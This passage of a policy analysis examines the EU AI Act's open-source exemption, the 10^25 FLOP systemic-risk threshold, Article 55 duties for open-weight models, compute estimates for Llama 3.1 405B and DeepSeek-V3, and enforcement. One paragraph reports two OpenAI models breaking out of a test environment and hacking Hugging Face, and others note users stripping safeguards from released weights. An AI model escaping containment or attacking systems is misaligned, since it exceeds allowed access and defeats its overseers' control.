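- a ban on distributing the model or its components;
- a requirement for further licensing once a product passes a certain number of users;
- a requirement to buy a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

Llama 2's licence fails these tests, as Amanda Brock of OpenUK had maintained.

The guidelines are less consistent about safety terms. Paragraph 80 allows no restrictions on use except those that secure attribution and sharing on comparable terms, but paragraph 84 lets licensors include "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Such terms must be proportionate to the risk, rest on objective criteria and not single out particular groups of users. BLOOM's provider could now argue that its licence qualifies for the exemption, but it would have to justify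 forbidding each use on the licence's list.

The provider must also not monetise the model, and the Commission reads this widely. A provider fails if it

- gives the model free to academics but charges businesses or large users;
- makes users buy support, training or maintenance in order to get access;
- hosts the model only on its own site and charges for entry or shows paid advertising there;
- collects personal data as a condition of access, unless it does so strictly for the model's security and gains nothing from it commercially.

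On personal data the guidelines are stricter than the Act. Recital 103 also tolerates processing that improves the software's compatibility or interoperability.

A company can keep the exemption for an open model while selling optional support, extensions or a premium version with more features, as long as the open model stays free and fully usable without them. The monetisation test does not apply to dealings between microenterprises.

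Finally, the provider has to publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage in enough detail for others to run and change the model. The usage information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what someone needs to build it into a system, which is close to what a good model card contains.

### When a model poses systemic risk

A provider that meets all these tests still loses the exemption if its model poses systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

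*Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission must adjust this threshold when changes in technology require it, but the consolidated text of July 2026 keeps the original figure.

Besides the main training run, the total must include fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples. Providers who start from existing weights or merge several models must also add the computation that went into those. They can leave out safety testing, failed experiments and, when they distil a model (train it to imitate a larger one), the training of the larger model. The last exclusion matters for open releases, because a developer can distil a small model from a huge one without counting the huge one's training. The estimate need only be accurate to within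 30 percent.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the dataset, benchmark results and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Counting these users is simple for a paid service but close to impossible when the model is a file that circulates freely. A provider can ask for a review after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

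A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the threshold. Since developers allocate computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main training run begins. A developer may therefore have to give notice months before deciding whether to release the weights. In the notice, the provider states the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it was reached.

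With the notice, the provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. The best argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission's standard for this changes over time, and it also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. The provider of a model slightly above the 10^25 threshold therefore has a better case once rival models are much more advanced.

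Existing or planned safeguards do not count as a rebuttal. The Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks, so its provider must keep assessing and mitigating them. The provider can count these safeguards towards its Article 55 duties. This seems right, since otherwise any provider could avoid the duties by promising to carry them out. The rule especially suits open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

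The duties still apply while the Commission considers the provider's argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition.

### Article 55 after the weights are out

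Article 55 requires providers to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The Commission considers that these duties last through the model's whole lifecycle, including its use by others. Its guidelines do not explain how the duties apply to copies that people have already downloaded, so providers have to work this out from the wording of each duty.

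Evaluation is the easiest obligation to meet. After releasing the weights, the provider can keep testing them with standard protocols and simulated attacks. But if it tests only the version with safeguards intact, it will learn little about the altered versions other people run.

Mitigation is much harder, because the provider cannot recall the copies. It can only issue a warning, publish a safer version or take down the download page. The guidelines call for thorough measures "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model", and for an open model the key decision is whether to publish it. Any safeguard that must withstand a determined user has to be in place before publication, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

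Providers must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. A provider with an API can search its own records of how people used the model. A provider whose model weights are downloaded has no such records and depends on users, researchers and the press to learn of incidents. It can reasonably keep a public address for reports and investigate those it receives, but it cannot report incidents it has no way of knowing about.

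The cybersecurity duty applies in full until the model is released. Release removes most of the duty's purpose, because anyone can then download the model without stealing it, but the duty still makes sense for the provider's own infrastructure and unpublished versions. Recital 115 allows this reading because it requires protection along the entire lifecycle only "if appropriate".

Providers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice. Those who do not sign it must explain their alternative measures and, according to the guidelines, may face more requests for information and for access to the model.

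### Modifiers, older models and fines

Most people who download an open model and train it further do not become providers. The European Commission sets the threshold for further training at a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. Modifiers who exceed it have to document only their own changes and the data they added. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties.

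The Commission concedes that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute. Training a model to ignore its safeguards takes far less, so someone who does this and republishes the result acquires no duties as a model provider. The Commission justifies this threshold on the grounds that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such large modifications would change the risk. This implies that the original provider is responsible for anticipating smaller modifications, and that no other provider has to assess them.

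The duties apply to models placed on the market on or after 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers of earlier models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The later date also covers updates that the same provider makes to an earlier model, because they belong to the same lifecycle. Providers need not retrain an earlier model to remove data if doing so is impossible, but they must disclose and justify the gap.

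The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can demand information, test a model, order mitigation or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A non-profit with almost no revenue thus faces the same €15 million ceiling as a mid-sized company, though the Commission can count following the Code in a provider's favour when it sets the fine.

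### Three calculations with models from 2024

For large language models of the ordinary "dense" kind, which use all their parameters for every piece of text, the guidelines give an approximate formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads. The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to work out how to adjust the weights.

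A typical small model of 2024 has 8 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above 10^23, so the model is general-purpose, and far below 10^25. If its developer publishes the weights and usage information under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, and does not monetise the model, the exemption applies. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the licence adds a cap on user numbers, the developer must also prepare both sets of documentation and, if based outside the EU, appoint an EU representative. Someone who retrains this model would become a provider only if the retraining used more than 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 5 trillion further tokens.

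Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold. The Act therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and unless Meta rebuts that presumption, the model can't qualify for the exemption under any licence. Meta has until August 2027 to comply because it released the model in 2024.

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needs a different calculation because it is a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only some of the parameters for each token, in this case 37 billion out of 671 billion. Under the guidelines, the simple formula applies only to dense models. It uses the total number of parameters, so it would put DeepSeek-V3 at 6.0 × 10^25, well over the threshold. The guidelines' general rule is to count the operations that training actually performs. With 37 billion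 active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. This estimate leaves out later fine-tuning and any private synthetic data, which would have to triple the total to change the outcome. DeepSeek-V3 can therefore have the exemption if its licence passes the tests, unless the Commission designates it under Annex XIII.

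## Where the positions part, and what the evidence shows

### Models withheld from Europe

Engler of Brookings predicted that developers who give models away would avoid legal risk by not publishing them, and LAION warned that open foundation models might become impossible to develop in Europe. Neither prediction has been fairly tested, because both concerned drafts with heavier duties than the final Act puts on most open models. A decision not to publish also leaves no record, so the only withheld models outsiders can identify are those a developer released elsewhere but kept out of the EU.

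The obvious case is Meta, which said in July 2024 that it would not release its future multimodal models, which handle images, audio and video as well as text, in the EU. Axios explained in *Meta won’t bring future multimodal AI models to EU* that Meta's difficulty was with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, not the AI Act. A month earlier, Meta had announced that it wanted to train its models on public data from European users, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* adds that the text-only Llama 3.1 models stayed available in the EU. They included the 405-billion-parameter model, which the Act presumes to pose systemic risk and which a company worried mainly about the Act would have held back first.

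The text of the GDPR cannot be the whole reason, because Meta planned to release the multimodal models in the UK, which had kept the GDPR in its own law, as ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* points out. The way EU regulators apply the GDPR may be part of the reason, but the UK comparison alone does not rule out the AI Act, which the UK does not have.

In April 2025 Meta wrote the exclusion into its licence for Llama 4. The clause, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, grants no rights in the multimodal models to people domiciled in the EU or companies based there, though Europeans may use products that others build with them. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* attributes the clause to the AI Act, but that is the outlet's own inference. The Act does give developers a reason to exclude the EU, because a clear exclusion frees them from its duties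 for models. But a model released that April had until August 2027 to comply, so Meta was under no immediate pressure.

Tencent, a Chinese technology company, went further in September 2025 with an image model whose licence does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea, according to ScanCode LicenseDB's *Tencent Hunyuan Community License Agreement*. The AI Act may have contributed to the EU's exclusion, but it can't explain the UK's.

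More recent evidence points away from a general retreat. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, found no publicly released model that a company delayed or withheld from the EU and UK in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that companies had built up their compliance staff and that regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models. It thinks US national security policy may now be the greater barrier. But GovAI looked at frontier models, so it would not have noticed if a small research group had given up. In October 2026 Mistral released Large 4, which it presented as the strongest open-weight model from outside China, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*.

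Signatures on the Code of Practice show which companies are willing to work with the AI Office, but they are weak evidence about deterrence. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 initial signatories that August. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 companies, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Several of them publish open weights, including Mistral, IBM, Google, Black Forest Labs and the French firm Pleias. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer is on the list. A small open developer has less reason to sign than a large closed one, because the exemption already relieves it of most of the duties in the transparency chapter.

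The Act has not ended open releases in Europe, as some claimed it would. It is still unknown whether it stopped particular volunteer projects. Where companies did withhold open models, data protection law is better documented as the cause than the Act is.

### What open-weight developers disclose

The exemption is based on the assumption that an open release already makes a model transparent. In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University graded more than 45 text and image generators described as "open" on 14 features, including training data, code, documentation and licensing. They marked each feature as open, partly open or closed. Many of the models were open-weight at best, and developers commonly withheld information about the training and fine-tuning data. They called the practice of labelling such models open "open-washing"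 and warned that the Act gave companies a new reason to do it, because the label now carried a legal benefit.

Their survey describes models from before the duties applied. The European Open Source AI Index continues this kind of grading, and its entry for a Tencent video model of November 2025, *HunyuanVideo*, looks much like the older ones. The reviewers found the weights on Hugging Face but no sources for the training data of either the base model or the finished one. This single entry can't show how common such gaps are across the industry.

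inno3's *Open Source and AI*, an analysis by a French open-source consultancy, objects that the Act's definition guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical chance of reproducing the model. It names Llama and Mistral 7B-Instruct as cases of open-washing. Llama is a fair example, and contributors to an Open Source Initiative forum thread, *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, make the same complaint about the EU exclusion in Llama 4. But the Commission's guidelines now deny such licences the exemption, so Meta gains publicity from the label and no legal relief. Mistral's example is weaker, since the company released its first model under a permissive licence.

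A more serious weakness is that the exemption is broader than its rationale. Exempt providers need not document the training process, computing resources or energy use, and nobody can determine these from the published weights. The authorities therefore lack this information, even though training compute determines whether the model qualifies for the exemption.

That leaves the public summary of training data. The AI Office's template covers the types of content, their sources and how the developer collected them, and for web scraping, the crawler and the main domains. Compliance in the first year was poor. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many developers had supplied only cursory information or none, and that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with copyright rules.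 Some of these companies had not published the summary. Euractiv does not separate open developers from closed ones, so its report doesn't show whether open developers did better.

Lawmakers have begun to look for a stronger incentive for developers to disclose their training data. inno3 notes that in March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a report recommending that the law presume a developer used a protected work unless it had been fully transparent about its training data. The French Senate passed a bill with a similar presumption in April. Neither step has changed the Act, but such a presumption would put even a developer with an open licence at a legal disadvantage if it did not disclose its data.

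### The risk that open weights add

The case against exempting powerful models rests on the facts that users can remove the safeguards from released weights and that the developer cannot recall the copies. Hardly anyone now disputes either fact. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written by an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, accepts both. It adds that people can run such models where nobody monitors them, but it also says that open weights have large benefits for researchers and for users with few resources.

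This explains how harm could happen but not how much harm a release adds. Researchers call that increase the marginal risk, measured against what people could already do with search engines, closed models and other existing tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed that assessors first name the threat, then establish how serious it is without the model and what defences exist, and then ask what the open model changes. When they applied this method to existing studies of misuse, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found that most studies had not made the comparison. The evidence was too limited to establish or rule out a large marginal risk.

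Open models have since become much more capable. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI, found that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models, which perform nearly as well as the best models and cost less. It also found that the risks are growing with the models' capabilities, and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave. The committee is making a geopolitical case, and part of its report is classified. Its first recommendation is to build an American alternative, which suggests it worries more about where the models come from than about the release of weights.

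The most serious incident of 2026 involved a closed developer, OpenAI. In July, two of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, as Stan (2026) recounts in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Keeping the weights private did not prevent this, but OpenAI could investigate the models and change how it ran them. No developer can do that for copies on other people's machines. If open models reach the same level of capability some months later, they could cause similar incidents.

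If a legal test considers only marginal risk, each new release can look acceptable while the total risk rises, because a second dangerous model adds little once one of equal ability is available for download. The Act largely avoids this problem by comparing a model with the most advanced models of any kind. This comparison makes sense if near-frontier capabilities are dangerous in themselves. A European developer could fairly reply that its release changes little when a comparable Chinese model is already online, and no published measurement settles that argument.

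### Training compute as a dividing line

The Future Society had favoured training compute because developers know the figure in advance. The method works only if compute tracks capability, and two open models from 2024 cast doubt on that. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This presumption covers Llama 3.1 405B, which used almost four times that amount, but not DeepSeek-V3, which used about a third of it. DeepSeek-V3 came out only five months after Llama and used less than a tenth of the compute, yet it scored higher on two tests in DeepSeek's technical report. It scored 75.9 percent against Llama's 73.3 on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, and 90.2 against 73.8 on a set of competition mathematics problems.

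The difficulty grows each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 operations to produce today takes 1.7 × 10^24 a year later and 2.8 × 10^23 after two years. This matters most if the concern is a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help with a serious cyberattack. The Act's own standard moves with the most advanced models, so it is not necessarily meant to cover a model that only matches the leaders of two years ago. By that standard, the threshold is also too broad, since it still covers Llama 3.1 405B long after better models overtook it.

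Distillation makes the computation count even less reliable. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers rests on capabilities they extracted from American models. If that is right, part of the computation behind those capabilities was used to train the American models, and the Commission's guidelines leave it out of the Chinese models' totals.

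Even informed observers disagree about which providers have models above the systemic-risk threshold. inno3 lists about a dozen, including DeepSeek, whose V3 model is well below the threshold under the guidelines' method. A later DeepSeek model may exceed it, but an outsider would need its training figures to know.

The Commission had not changed the threshold by July 2026, so the Act's remedy for a model like DeepSeek-V3 is to designate it as posing systemic risk. Officials must find the model and justify the designation, whereas a provider must notify the Commission itself when its model meets the threshold.

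### Enforcement against developers abroad

Engler warned that developers could publish outside the EU, and the Commission has had powers to respond since 2 August 2026. Gao (2026) writes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the AI Office also opened channels for public complaints, whistleblowers, and reports from firms that build on models.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models were among the recipients, but did not name them. The Commission asked recipients how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor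 use after release. These questions suit closed models better, because anyone can download weights that are already online, and the developer cannot monitor what people do with them.

In September, asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

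There appears to be no public record of a provider notifying the Commission that an open-weight model poses systemic risk, or of the Commission designating or investigating such a model. *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, but no such list seems to be public. The lack of a record does not prove that the Commission has ignored open models, since it has not named the August recipients, and Llama 3.1 405B, an obvious candidate, has until August 2027 to comply.

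Stanciuc reports that EU bodies have begun to examine Chinese open-weight models. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, is studying their abilities, weaknesses and risks alongside leading American and European systems, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing a couple of them. The centre runs the models on its own secure computers and has not asked the developers for special access. For the same access to a closed model, officials would need the provider's cooperation or a formal demand. But an official said that safety and security are not the main focus of the centre's tests, and nobody has presented the tests as a step towards designation.

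Staffing limits what the AI Office can do. Stan put its evaluation unit at 36 people in July 2026. Two months later, a *New York Times* investigation, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, counted about 40 in its AI safety unit. In November, The Future Society and other groups wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked for the capacity to check those declarations, including compute figures. Open weights help only partly, because an official can count the parameters in the file, but normally only the developer knows the amount of training data.

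The Act is harder to enforce against a developer with no staff, assets or sales in Europe. If the developer claims the exemption, it does not even need an EU representative whom the Commission could question. If the Commission ordered a recall, it could press hosting sites to remove the model, but existing copies would stay in use. The Commission's leverage over Chinese developers may increase as they look for revenue. The House Homeland Security Committee found that they have begun to monetise their open models, and a company that wants European customers has a reason to avoid a fine or a ban.
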